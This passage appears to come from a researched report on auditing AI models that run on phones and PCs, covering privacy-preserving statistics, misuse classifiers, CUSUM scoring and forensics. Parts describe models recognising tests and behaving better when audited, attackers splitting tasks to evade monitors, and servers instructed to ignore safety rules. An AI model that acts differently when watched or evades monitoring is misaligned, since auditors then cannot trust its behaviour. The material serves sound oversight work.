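Apple already recommends that developers have an app fetch its latest prompt from a server when it starts, keep a copy for offline use, and try a new prompt on a small group of users first. The same arrangement would also work for test questions, but it means that a developer can change an app's behaviour without releasing a new version, or give the auditor's phone a different prompt from everyone else's.

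As with a nonce, a dishonest owner could forward the questions to another phone, so the app should return an attestation signed with the tested phone's own key, ideally one that also covers the answer. The test also reaches only the model the testing app can use, so it would not detect an unapproved model inside another app.

The auditor has to decide whether to announce the tests. An announced test is enough if owners are honest and the auditor is looking for failed updates or faults on particular chips, and it lets owners choose a time when the phone is charging. But a dishonest owner can use the warning to install the approved model.

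With unannounced tests, the owner agrees once and the questions arrive at random times, so the approved model has to be ready at all times. But an owner can avoid a test by staying offline, and a long flight or an empty battery could equally cause a missed deadline. A reasonable compromise is to announce the month but not the hour or the questions, and to follow up on phones that repeatedly miss their tests.

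### Recognising a test

An unannounced test doesn't help if the software can recognise it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads.

Simon explains that apps on a Mac never reach Apple's model directly, because a system service opens each session for them. A phone maker could use such a service to give an auditor's app a more careful model than other apps get. The auditor can make this harder by sending questions through several ordinary-looking apps or by testing the finished features with real messages.

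The model might also detect a test from its wording, since thousands of short texts about a nurse, a surgeon and an unclear pronoun don't resemble a real user's messages. An auditor can put the same ambiguity in an ordinary conversation about dinner plans or a late train and compare the results. If the model behaves much better on the obvious test questions, it may be detecting them, although the greater length of the conversations could also explain the difference.

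Auditors can publish half of their test questions and keep the other half secret for testing the next version of the model, perhaps inside sealed hardware. If the new model improves only on the published half, the developer has probably trained it to pass the test.

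## Statistics gathered from many devices

AI Forensics could show how Apple's model summarises an ambiguous message, but not how many such messages people receive. Counting them would require data from phones in daily use, whose owners may not want to hand over their messages. An auditor often needs only a total, such as how many phones run an unapproved model or how many requests the guardrails blocked last week. A company can collect such totals without being able to read any individual phone's record.

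### What epsilon means

Even a total can reveal information about one person. If a clinic reports that 41 patients have asked its health assistant about HIV, and the figure rises to 42 after one new patient joins, anyone who knows the new patient can guess what they asked.

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the published figure. Let *D* be the data from all devices, *D*′ the same data without one of the devices, and *M* the noisy calculation. For every set *S* of possible results:

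Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) is in *S*]

The same must hold with *D* and *D*′ swapped. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one device can influence the result. At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so no result is more than 2.7 times as likely with a particular phone's data as without it. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain phone was misused can raise that estimate to at most 2.7% after seeing the total. At ε = 14, the factor is about 1.2 million, and the same person could become almost certain.

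Privacy losses add up across reports, so four weekly reports on the same phones, each with ε = 1, can have a combined ε of 4. A system that publishes regularly therefore needs a privacy budget, a limit on the combined ε.

### Noise on each phone or on the total

Suppose that ten out of a million phones have been misused, and that an auditor wants to count them with ε = 1.

One option is randomised response, in which each phone adds its own noise. It sends the correct answer, yes or no, with probability *p* and the wrong one otherwise:

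*p* = e^ε / (1 + e^ε) = 0.731

If *n* phones send *Y* yes answers, the auditor estimates the number of misused phones as:

(*Y* − (1 − *p*) × *n*) / (2*p* − 1)

On average, the million phones send 268,946 yes answers, of which only about seven come from misused phones. If no phone had been misused, the average would be 268,941. The difference is five, but *Y* typically varies by 443 through chance alone. The standard error of the estimate is:

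√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)) / (2*p* − 1) = 443 / 0.462 ≈ 960

This noise is too large for the ten misused phones to be detected. About 1,900 phones would have to be misused for the expected count to be two standard errors above zero.

Alternatively, a protected program can collect the correct answers, total them and add noise once, to the sum. The usual choice is Laplace noise, whose standard deviation is √2/ε, or about 1.4 here. The published figure is within three of the true count 95% of the time, so the ten phones are easy to detect. With ten million phones, the error would still be about 1.4, compared with about 3,000 for randomised response.

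Talwar, Jina and colleagues (2023) write in *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* that adding noise on each device requires little trust but has provably limited usefulness. Adding noise to the total is far more accurate, but people have to trust whatever handles the answers before the noise is added.

Both calculations also assume that the phones can recognise misuse without error. If a classifier wrongly flagged one phone in 1,000, the total would be about 1,010, and the ten real cases would be indistinguishable from the false alarms even without added noise.

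### Google's system, step by step

Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe how Google adds noise to a total that its own staff can't see:

1. The phone selects the data for a study, such as a transcript, and downloads a public key from a key service that runs in trusted execution environments (TEEs). It checks that a public log lists both the key service's software and the study's rules.
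2. The phone encrypts the data and attaches the rules, called an access policy. The policy names the programs that may process the data, the privacy parameters they must apply and the number of times they may use each upload. The phone sends everything to temporary storage and can then go offline.
3. The key service releases decryption keys only to programs in TEEs whose attested measurements match the policy.
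4. A language model in one of these TEEs reads each upload separately and sorts it into a category. The software resets the model's internal state before the next upload.
5. Another program limits how much each upload can contribute, adds up the categories and adds noise.
6. The key service records that the pipeline has used these uploads, and only then releases the key to the result. The analysts see only the noisy totals.

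The record in step 6 stops analysts from repeating the same count many times and averaging out the noise. The key service stores this record in the same database as the decryption keys, so an operator who wiped the record by restarting the service would also lose the keys.

Google first used this type of system to find new words for its keyboard, Gboard, and announced this in March 2025 in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025). The version with a language model followed in October. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes its use in Recorder, an app for Pixel phones that transcribes and summarises speech. Google wanted to know whether people were recording business meetings, reminders or notes to self. The phones upload some transcripts from users who have switched on the "Improve for everyone"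 setting. Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion weights, sorts the transcripts by topic, and Google receives the totals with ε = 1.

*Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, June 2026) reported batches of up to roughly 100,000 inputs. The system still ran only on ordinary processors, which made it hard to use models with more than 20 billion weights.

Lagzdin and Ramage call this a guarantee for each user, but Cheu and colleagues apply ε to each upload. The two are the same only if a phone uploads once in the period. If one person's phone contributes to five counts, the combined ε can reach 5. Google plans to let the system group uploads by person and week before it adds the noise.

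### Small numbers and heavy users

An analyst can list the categories in advance or let the system discover them. Discovery is riskier for privacy because the mere appearance of a rare category could show that someone's data was in the batch. Tandon's joking example is a recording about an alien encounter. The system therefore withholds categories with very low counts.

This also affects the ten misused phones. Systems that discover categories need a second parameter, δ (delta), a small allowance for results that break the ε limit. Under one standard rule, a category appears only if its noisy count exceeds:

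1 + ln(1 / 2δ) / ε

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00000001, the threshold is about 19, so a category with ten phones would usually be left out. An auditor looking for rare misuse should therefore name the category in advance.

The limit on contributions can also hide heavy misuse. If phones report how many requests their guardrails blocked, concealing one phone's 5,000 blocked requests would take an enormous amount of noise, so the system cuts such values down to a maximum. If the analyst doesn't set the maximum, the system estimates a value that about 83% of uploads stay below. This works well for typical users, but a phone used for fraud all day may be among the other 17%, and the total would understate its activity. Counting phones with at least one blocked request would be more reliable than counting the requests.

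### When the hardware fails

The Recorder system's language model has to read the transcripts, so they exist in readable form inside the TEE. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as the length of an encrypted upload or the timing of a program. They also assume that the chip maker doesn't collude with Google. Outsiders can't verify that the key service deletes expired keys on time, because the service relies on a clock that the operator controls.

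Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, proposed a second layer of protection in May 2026. It uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals the sum of many reports but no single report. Google Research's *Federated Analytics*, a post from 2020, describes an older version in which phones add masks that cancel out. Suppose phones A, B and C want to report 1, 0 and 1. Each pair agrees on a secret number, which one phone adds and the other subtracts:

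| Phone | True value | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +37 +18 | 56 |
| B | 0 | −37 +52 | 15 |
| C | 1 | −52 −18 | −69 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Real systems use remainders after division by a large number, so a masked value reveals nothing about the original. But if phone B loses its connection before sending its value, the masks no longer cancel, and the other phones have to help repair the sum. Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues (2024) point out in *Willow* that this is awkward, because if ten phones become available per second, gathering 10,000 takes over 15 minutes, and the first may have gone offline by then.

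Their protocol needs only one message from each phone. Gascón and Raykova's design closely resembles it. In simplified form:

1. A small committee, which can consist of other phones, creates a public key. No member holds the whole matching secret key.
2. Each phone adds a fresh secret key to its value. For example, A sends 1 + 40 = 41, B sends 0 + 25 = 25 and C sends 1 + 70 = 71. Each phone also sends its secret key, encrypted for the committee.
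3. The server adds the masked values and gets 137. It can add the encrypted keys too, without being able to read them.
4. The committee decrypts only the sum of the keys, 135. The server subtracts it and gets 2.

The real encryption is more complicated than addition, but encrypted values can still be added together, and so can their keys. For a report of 100,000 numbers, a phone uploaded less than 500 kilobytes, and the server needed 407 milliseconds of computing per phone.

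A dishonest server could ask the committee for the key to a single report and claim it was for a sum. In the stronger version of Willow, verifiers therefore check how many contributions the sum includes and that none is counted more than once. Their work grows with the number of phones. In *WillowFold*, Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2026) replaced this work with a proof of under 60 kilobytes that covers 8 million phones and takes less than a second to check. They also found and closed a gap in Willow's security proof involving attackers who build their own report from other people's encrypted ones.

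Gascón and Raykova run the aggregation inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The TEE proves which program is running, but that program never decrypts an individual report. An attacker who breaks into the TEE finds only encrypted values and would also have to corrupt the committee to decrypt them. In Willow, more than half of the committee's members must be honest. Bell-Clark and colleagues leave open how to choose the members, which matters if the company running the server can also create fake phones and get them onto the committee.

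With this protection, the system can only add numbers. A language model can't sort transcripts that stay encrypted, so the phone has to turn its data into numbers first.

### SafetyCore and what is already running

Gascón and Raykova intend the design for SafetyCore, an Android service that classifies content on the phone. Google Messages uses it to warn people about sensitive images. According to Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore*, the phone sends neither the content nor the classifications to Google. That protects users, but it also means Google doesn't know how often the warnings are right.

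With secure aggregation, the phones could report figures on how well the classifier works while the images stay on the device. Google hopes to measure the share of warnings that are correct and adjust the classifier accordingly. But nothing on the phone shows which warnings were correct. The phone could count how often people open an image despite the warning, but some would open a correctly flagged image anyway. The count would also leave out images that the classifier misses, because they produce no warning.

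It isn't entirely clear whether this measurement has begun. Gascón and Raykova write that they are using the system with the SafetyCore team, but also that SafetyCore "will leverage" it. They give no value for ε. The state of Google's projects is roughly this:

| Purpose | Status |
|---|---|
| Finding new words for Gboard | In use, announced in March 2025 |
| Sorting Recorder transcripts by topic | In use, announced in October 2025 |
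| Training Gboard's models | In use, described in September 2026 |
| Rating the accuracy of Recorder's summaries | Planned, as part of richer analyses on faster chips |
| Grouping Recorder data without preset categories | Planned |
| Measuring SafetyCore's classifiers | Announced in May 2026, start unclear |

The planned projects are more useful to an auditor than the Recorder topics. Ratings of summaries would show how the on-device model behaves with real recordings. Grouping without preset categories could reveal uses that nobody thought to ask about. *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) describes a way to do this kind of grouping for chatbot conversations.

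### Apple's noisier answers

Apple adds the noise on each device. For Genmoji, which are emoji that users create from a description, Apple randomly polls phones whose owners have agreed to share Device Analytics. The poll checks whether the owner has used a certain fragment of a description, and the phone sends either the true answer or a random one. Apple sets the noise so that a term can be discovered only if hundreds of people use it. A prompt that only ten fraudsters share would therefore stay hidden, as Apple intends for any rare prompt.

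Whole emails are too varied for this method, so Apple has a language model write artificial emails on many topics and sends participating phones a numerical description of each. Each phone compares these descriptions with a few recent real emails and reports, again with noise, which artificial email is closest. Apple learns which topics are common and can test its summaries on similar artificial emails, but it doesn't learn how the model summarised the real ones.

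The main advantage is that Apple's servers never receive the exact answers. Outsiders can also examine the software that adds the noise, because it is on their own devices. Chourasia, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined it in *Auditing Apple's DifferentialPrivacy.framework* and reported bugs and misconfigurations.

Researchers had criticised Apple for adding too little noise in older features. According to 9to5Mac, one team found that Apple used an ε of 6 on macOS and 14 on iOS 10. Frank McSherry, a co-inventor of differential privacy, considered anything much above 1 not very reassuring. Imperial College London's *Privacy gaps in Apple's data collection scheme revealed* describes an attack that can infer a person's usual emoji skin tone or political leaning from this kind of noisy data. Apple's account of Genmoji gives no ε, so outsiders can't tell from it how strong the current protection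 is.

### Can these totals serve as an audit?

Google and Apple built these systems to improve their products, and they choose what to measure. Google looked for topics in Recorder users' transcripts. A regulator might prefer to know how often a summary says the opposite of what someone said in a meeting.

The Recorder system also doesn't prove which question the company asked. Its access policy fixes the noise but not the language model's prompt, because the privacy guarantee holds whatever the prompt is. Developers can change the prompt whenever they like, so outsiders can check that only noisy totals leave the TEE, but not what the totals mean. A company could report that almost no recordings involve fraud after telling the model to count only those that contain the word "fraud".

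Optional participation is another weakness. If 30% of owners took part, and the owners of the ten misused phones were as likely to do so as anyone else, the data would have a 97% chance of including at least one of those phones. But people who misuse a phone have good reason to leave the setting off. A count of zero is therefore weak evidence about them, although the same data may still be good evidence of how the model treats ordinary users.

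Hostile devices can also submit false data. A phone with a modified operating system can report the approved model's hash, 7c41, while running something else. In a secure aggregation system that doesn't check inputs, a single phone could report a million blocked requests and ruin the total. Willow has no such check, though Bell-Clark and colleagues believe one could be added. Limiting each upload's contribution reduces the damage it can do, but thousands of fake phones could still distort the total.

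Noise protects privacy against fake phones. If a server mixed one real report with 999 fake ones that all said zero, the exact sum would reveal the real report, but the noisy sum wouldn't. Noise doesn't stop fake reports from distorting the total. To guard against that, the system could require each phone to attest its software and have the TEE check this before counting the report. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) mentions an Intel system, OpenFL, that uses TEEs at both ends in this way to keep manipulated updates out of a jointly trained model.

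A total of ten doesn't identify the ten phones, because the privacy guarantee prevents that. The auditor can still narrow the search when the devices belong to organisations. Suppose 200 hospitals use the same AI tablet and each tablet counts towards one hospital. The noise on each hospital's count is still only 1.4, and on average it shifts one or two of the 200 counts by more than five. Ten altered tablets in one hospital would therefore stand out, and the auditor could inspect that hospital. This could harm the hospital's reputation, since differential privacy for each tablet protects only the individual tablet.

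### Letting an outsider ask

The system that Daly and colleagues describe comes closer to what an auditor needs. It trains Gboard's models but can run any analysis written in Python. The complete program is part of the access policy, so it appears in the public log before phones upload anything. The design also separates the role of writing the program from that of operating the servers, so an auditor could write the program if Google or a law allowed it.

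The program can still load unpublished settings while it runs, and these could include a prompt. The auditor should write the prompt into the program or, to keep it secret while phones are answering it, put a hash of the prompt there and reveal the text after the study.

The auditor would also need the phones to collect the right data. A program on a server can't count disabled guardrails that the phones don't report, and the manufacturer controls the reporting software. The auditor would need a share of the privacy budget too, since a company could otherwise use up every upload on its own questions before the auditor's program runs.

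The company would still operate the servers and could leave out some uploads. In Willow, by Bell-Clark and colleagues, a malicious server can exclude honest phones from the sum. The auditor should therefore ask how many phones were eligible, how many replied and how many the total includes, and have a way to check the answers.

An auditor could buy 50 ordinary phones and have them report a made-up category that no other phone uses. The company can't read the encrypted reports, so it can't easily tell which phones belong to the auditor. If the study is supposed to include every upload, the published count for that category should be close to 50. With ε = 1, a count of 48 or 52 would be normal, but a count of 31 would mean reports were going missing.

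## Detecting misuse and unusual behaviour without a stored history

Statistics from many phones can show that ten were misused, but they can't identify those phones and are available only after the misuse has happened. To stop misuse as it happens, software on the device has to detect it, often without any record of earlier requests.

### What a detector can't see

Without stored requests, a detector has no baseline for normal use. Forty translations at three in the morning are normal for a nurse on night shift but odd for a schoolchild, and the detector can't distinguish the two. It also can't link one session to another or search earlier requests for a newly discovered kind of abuse.

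Suppose a fraudster wants a company's customers to pay their bills into the wrong bank account, and uses the model on a phone to prepare the message:

- On Monday, the fraudster asks the model to describe the writing style of a few emails from the company's finance director.
- On Tuesday, they ask for a polite letter telling customers about a new bank account.
- On Wednesday, they paste in the letter and ask for a version in the style described on Monday.
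- On Thursday, they ask for a shorter and more urgent version.

Office workers make requests like these every day. Anyone who saw all four together might wonder why the finance director needed help imitating their own style. But each request comes in a new session, so the phone's filter has access to only one at a time.

Real attackers split up their work too. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group, probably backed by the Chinese state, that used Claude against about thirty organisations. The group gave Claude small tasks that looked innocent and hid the overall purpose. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts.

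*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measured how much seeing more of a conversation helps to detect misuse. The test includes 582 harmful tasks for AI agents, each split into three to thirteen requests. A second AI model, called a monitor, read the conversations and scored how suspicious they were, with a limit of 10% on false alarms. It caught 78% of the harmful tasks when it saw only the current message, and 94% to 96% when it saw the whole conversation so far. The 78% is probably that high because many of the tasks contain a step that is harmful in itself, whereas none of the fraudster's four requests is.

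If a phone shows a monitor only the current conversation, the monitor can't connect it with conversations from other days. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to make such connections. It groups similar requests from different accounts, and when a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads its requests together. In a test with simulated hacking campaigns hidden among 100 times as many harmless conversations, the system caught 85% of the campaigns, while a monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 68%. To catch as many, the ordinary monitor would have had to refuse 9.0% of harmless conversations instead of 4.3%. The system's advantage shrank as the amount of harmless traffic grew.

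Brown and colleagues also found that their system flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but not as a single conversation grew longer. A phone that keeps no record of past sessions therefore lacks the more useful kind of history. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) argues that nobody can detect this kind of misuse from individual prompts. Its example is a person who gets a remote job under a fake identity. The AI provider could discover this only by comparing many users' requests.

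### Classifiers small enough for a phone

The usual guardrail on a device is a classifier, a small model that labels a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe. Developers often rate classifiers by their F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items the classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A perfect classifier scores 100.

Meta released an early safety classifier for phones in 2024. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes how they shrank a language model from 2.8 gigabytes to 440 megabytes by removing some layers, storing the weights at 4 bits each, and cutting the output vocabulary from 128,000 tokens to the 20 it needs, such as "safe", "unsafe" and the numbers of the harm categories. On a Motorola phone, the verdict began to appear within 2.5 seconds. In Meta's own English test, the classifier had an F1 score of 90.4 and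 wrongly flagged 8.4% of harmless items. It was less reliable in some other languages, with a false alarm rate of 13.5% in German and an F1 score of 78.2 in Hindi.

Newer classifiers are even smaller. GLiGuard (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) has 0.3 billion weights and scores all its labels at once instead of writing out a verdict word by word. Its average F1 score on five collections of prompts was 87.7, compared with 82.5 for Llama Guard 4, which is 40 times as large, and 89.4 for the best model tested. One of the five collections belongs to the same dataset as GLiGuard's training examples, which may have raised its score slightly.

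A classifier can also check an answer as the model writes it and stop it before it is finished. The smallest Qwen3Guard model, with 0.6 billion weights, has a version that does this. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), this version averaged 79.2 on English answers, while the ordinary version, which waits for the complete answer, averaged 82.0. Both averages use the better of two strictness settings for each test.

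In *LiteLMGuard*, Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025) ran their prompt classifier on three Android phones, where a check took about 135 milliseconds. It correctly classified 97.75% of the prompts in their own test set. On two other collections of harmful prompts, some disguised to get past safety training, it stopped a little over 85%. This drop is a reason not to rely on a developer's own test set. LiteLMGuard also checks only the prompt, so it can't catch a harmful answer to an innocent question.

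Even much larger classifiers struggle when users disguise their requests. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 of them. PolyGuard-8B, one of the better balanced, missed 9.6% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9.1% of harmless ones. Under one type of attack, its F1 score for judging final answers fell to 29.9.

### Ten cases in a million

Misuse is rare, so even an excellent classifier mostly flags innocent people. Suppose that phones run a million AI sessions in a week and ten of them involve misuse. The classifier catches 99% of misuse and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless sessions:

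- True alarms: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only about 1% of the alarms are correct. An investigator would have to review about a thousand legitimate sessions to find the ten that involved misuse.

Catching the last 1% of misuse would barely change this result, because nearly all the alarms come from the harmless sessions. The false-alarm rate matters far more, and it depends heavily on the test. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) ran Llama Guard 3-8B, the larger relative of Meta's phone classifier, on five collections of mostly ordinary, harmless data, and it flagged 0.06% of the questions. In the test by Fedorov and colleagues, the same classifier flagged 4.0% of harmless English items, presumably because many were close to the line. The table applies these rates to the million sessions, assuming that every classifier catches 99% of misuse:

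| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06% (Llama Guard 3-8B, ordinary data) | 600 | 1.6% |
| 0.1% (the example) | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 4.0% (Llama Guard 3-8B, Meta's test) | 40,000 | 0.02% |
| 8.4% (Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, Meta's test) | 84,000 | 0.01% |

Some classifiers do worse than this on difficult harmless content. *Exstill* (2026), a paper from a chip maker with its own competing classifiers, reports that two Qwen3Guard models and one from OpenAI flagged between 17.8% and 29.2% of such content. A classifier with this problem can still have a high F1 score, because F1 depends on how common misuse is in the test. Pramod and colleagues avoid F1 for this reason.

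A session also gives the classifier many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of requests and a session contains 20 of them, about 2% of harmless sessions will trigger an alarm.

The harm these mistakes do depends on what happens after an alarm. If the phone refuses a request, a thousand people in a million have to rephrase a question, which most developers would accept, but if it reports its owner to the police, a thousand innocent people come under suspicion. Cloud providers can reduce that number by having a slower model or a member of staff read the flagged conversations. A phone could run a second classifier, but two classifiers trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, and a human reviewer would need to see the owner's private text.

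Some alarms are for requests that the AI refused. Pramod and colleagues altered copies of their harmful conversations so that the AI agent refused at the first harmful step. Most monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies, well over the 10% limit on false alarms. A person who made such a request may deserve attention, but an investigator should know that the model refused.

### A running score instead of a log

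A single flag is weak evidence, but a sudden increase in flags on one phone is stronger. The phone can detect an increase without keeping any requests by using a method called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for spotting faults on production lines. The phone stores one number, *S*, which starts at zero, and updates it after each request:

*S*(new) = max(0, *S*(old) + *w*)

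The weight *w* depends on whether the guardrail flagged the request. Suppose the guardrail normally flags 1% of a user's requests, and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 5%. A flag is five times as likely at the higher rate, so its weight is ln 5, or about 1.61. A request without a flag is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so its weight is ln(0.95 / 0.99), or about −0.041. The score never goes below zero, so months of innocent use can't lower it enough to hide later misuse. The phone raises an alarm when the score reaches 5.

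Three flags in a row bring the score to 4.83, just below the limit, and a fourth brings it to 6.44. Four flags still exceed the limit if up to 34 unflagged requests come between them. About 39 unflagged requests cancel one flagged request.

If the rate really has risen to 5%, the average change per request is:

0.05 × 1.61 − 0.95 × 0.041 ≈ 0.041

At this pace, the score reaches the limit of 5 after roughly 120 requests (5 / 0.041). At the normal rate of 1%, the average change is negative and the score stays near zero most of the time, but it still reaches 5 by chance about once every 11,000 requests. Someone who makes 30 requests a day would cause a false alarm about once a year.

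For one phone that is a good result, but a million such phones would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day. Raising the limit to 10 would reduce this to about 18 a day but roughly double the time to detection, to about 240 requests. Someone who needs only one harmful answer would get it long before reaching either limit.

The method also needs a realistic normal rate. Private statistics from many phones could supply an average, but a crime novelist or a nurse on a poisons helpline may trigger the guardrail every day. Their phones would need a rate learned from their own use.

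A high score means that the guardrail has recently flagged more requests than expected. If the phone also saves the time when the score last rose from zero, the investigator can estimate when the change began. The score doesn't show what the requests were or who made them. The owner may have lent the phone to a friend, or an update may have made the guardrail stricter. A low score doesn't rule out misuse, because the score also stays at zero if someone has switched the guardrail off. A second score that rises when flags become unusually rare could detect that, but if the guardrail normally flags 1% of requests, it would need several hundred requests to do so.

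The fraudster's four requests would probably not raise the score, since none of them looks harmful. The phone could do better by using a classifier rating of how suspicious each request is, instead of a yes or no, so that several slightly odd requests add up. Brown and colleagues combine weak signals in a similar way, but their system can then examine the requests together to determine whether they belong to one plan, which a phone that has kept only the score can't do.

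Like a log, the score needs a trusted execution environment (TEE) and protection against rollback, or the device holder could reset it to zero.

### Watching the programs around the model

An organisation can also look for local AI without examining any prompts. Many companies' staff computers run monitoring software that reports every program as it starts. Splunk, a security software maker, wrote a search rule for these reports called *Windows Local LLM Framework Execution*. Once an hour, the rule searches for the names of programs that run models locally, such as Ollama and LM Studio, and for commands that mention common AI libraries. It ignores web browsers and office software. The results show which program ran, on which computer, when, and under whose account.

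Most of what the rule finds will be legitimate. Splunk lists developers, data scientists, hobbyists and ordinary apps with a built-in model, as well as unrelated programs whose names match, such as "llama-backup". The rule is therefore off by default and doesn't raise an alert even when it is on. It is meant to give analysts a list of computers worth a closer look.

This approach uses a central log, but the log records which programs run instead of conversations. The log can show that an employee ran a language model at 2 a.m. on a computer that was supposed to have none, but not what the employee asked. The approach covers only computers that the organisation manages, and it misses programs that aren't on the list.

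### Traces left by accident

If investigators have the device, they may find records that nobody intended as evidence. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, tested what remains after someone uses three popular programs for running models on a PC. On Windows and Linux, Murtuza entered ten prompts in each program, shut the computer down and searched a copy of its disk:

| Program | Recovered from the disk |
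|---|---|
| LM Studio | All prompts and answers, with times, model names and settings |
| Ollama | All prompts typed into its own command line, but no answers |
| llama.cpp, prompt included in the start command | The prompts, from the computer's general list of past commands |
| llama.cpp, interactive mode | Nothing |

LM Studio keeps conversations so that users can reopen them, which makes it the best source for an investigator. It can also keep text from documents the user discussed with the model, even after the user deletes the originals. Ollama's history leaves out requests from other apps. For llama.cpp in interactive mode, the only source may be the computer's working memory, which an investigator has to copy while the program is running.

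The files can also help identify the model. Ollama keeps a list of hashes for each model it downloads, so an examiner can check which version was on the disk. This shows that the model was available, but not that it wrote a particular text.

None of these records is tamper-evident. LM Studio's conversations are ordinary text files that anyone with access to the computer can edit or delete. An examiner should check them against other evidence, such as the operating system's record of when the program ran. Murtuza tested versions from August 2025, and an update can change what a program saves or where. Murtuza suggests that makers offer organisations an optional audit log with linked hashes.

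Examiners have learned less from phones about the use of AI. *Exploring Apple Intelligence Artifacts in iOS* describes an examination of a complete iPhone 15 file system that a forensics company had supplied for a competition. The databases behind Apple Intelligence contained the owner's home address with its coordinates, contact details, and more than a thousand entries about connections between people, places and conversations. One entry referred to a text conversation with the number 6700 but didn't include the messages, which were in the phone's normal message store.

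The times in these databases could mislead an investigator. The entry was dated 1 December 2025, at a time that matched none of the messages with 6700, which ran from 4 November to 4 December. The examiner concluded that the date probably shows when the phone updated the database. This early examination, with several databases still to be analysed, has so far shown what Apple Intelligence had stored about the owner but not what the owner asked it to do.

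### Local models seen from outside

Investigators can sometimes find evidence of misuse without access to the user's device. In August 2025 the security firm ESET reported a program called PromptLock, which it described as the first known ransomware to use AI. Ransomware locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. Researchers at New York University then explained that PromptLock was their own prototype, and ESET had seen no sign of its use in a real attack. PromptLock relied on an open-weight model running on a private server, so no AI company would have had a log of its requests. Analysts could still read the prompts because they were written into the program, but prompts typed by hand would not have left a copy there.

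Researchers can also search the internet for servers that run local models. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but some owners open it to everyone, perhaps without realising. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that a 293-day search with Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet, found 175,108 open Ollama servers in 130 countries. A little over 30% of these servers were in China (The Hacker News, 2026). About 23,000 servers were online persistently and accounted for most of the activity, while 36% appeared only once.

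The researchers could see which models the servers offered and what those models could do. Nearly half of the servers offered models that could use tools, for example to run code or contact other systems. At least 201 had standard instructions for the model to ignore its safety rules. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could read only the instructions that servers exposed. They couldn't classify the networks behind 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the method. SentinelLABS warns that authorities often can't identify who is responsible for a server.

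A search like this shows what a server can do, but not what people have asked it. It also misses every isolated network and every computer that still uses Ollama's default setting, so it provides little information about the private systems that are hardest to audit.

As the 201 servers illustrate, whoever controls an open-weight model can remove its on-device guardrail, and nobody will notice unless they expect proof that the guardrail ran. Detection on the device is therefore most useful when the owner wants it or can't change the software.

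### Is detection on the device surveillance?

People argued about scanning private devices before today's chatbots existed. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos with fingerprints of known child abuse images before uploading them to its cloud storage. After about 30 matches, Apple's staff would review the matching pictures and could report the user. Running the check on the user's device instead of a server is called client-side scanning.

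*Bugs in Our Pockets*, by fourteen computer security specialists (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), argues against the idea because scanning can expose everything on a device, including things the owner never meant to share, and searches everyone without prior suspicion. Changing the list of forbidden content would turn the same software against political speech, and users would have no easy way to notice. The scanner would also give hackers another program to attack, and because it runs on the user's device, criminals could study it and learn to avoid it. Within weeks of Apple's announcement, outsiders had extracted the company's matching program and made unrelated pictures that produced the same fingerprint.

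Apple replied that it would use only fingerprints supplied by child safety organisations in at least two countries, and would refuse government demands to add anything else. The first commitment addresses the fear of secret changes by one organisation, but a company can't promise to refuse a demand that is backed by law. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022.

Levy and Robinson (2022), two senior technical officials at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, defended scanning in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*. They found no reason why it couldn't be safe in many situations, and wanted experts to judge each design on its details instead of rejecting the whole approach. Their argument has some force here because on-device detectors differ greatly in what they reveal. A guardrail that blocks an answer without reporting it gives outsiders no information about the user. A sealed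 CUSUM score that an investigator can read only with a court order reveals a little. A classifier that sends flagged conversations to a company or the police does what *Bugs in Our Pockets* warns about, and it has to judge language, which is much harder than matching a known picture.

An update could turn a guardrail that never reports anyone into a tool of censorship by changing what it blocks, or could make it start reporting people. A public register of guardrail versions would help outsiders notice either change.

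Pramod and colleagues, who build monitors, call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and count false alarms as an ethical problem. Forensic examination raises similar concerns, even though it normally involves one suspect and requires legal authority. Murtuza writes that a person's prompts can be "more revealing than a private diary" and wants search warrants to state precisely what examiners may look for.

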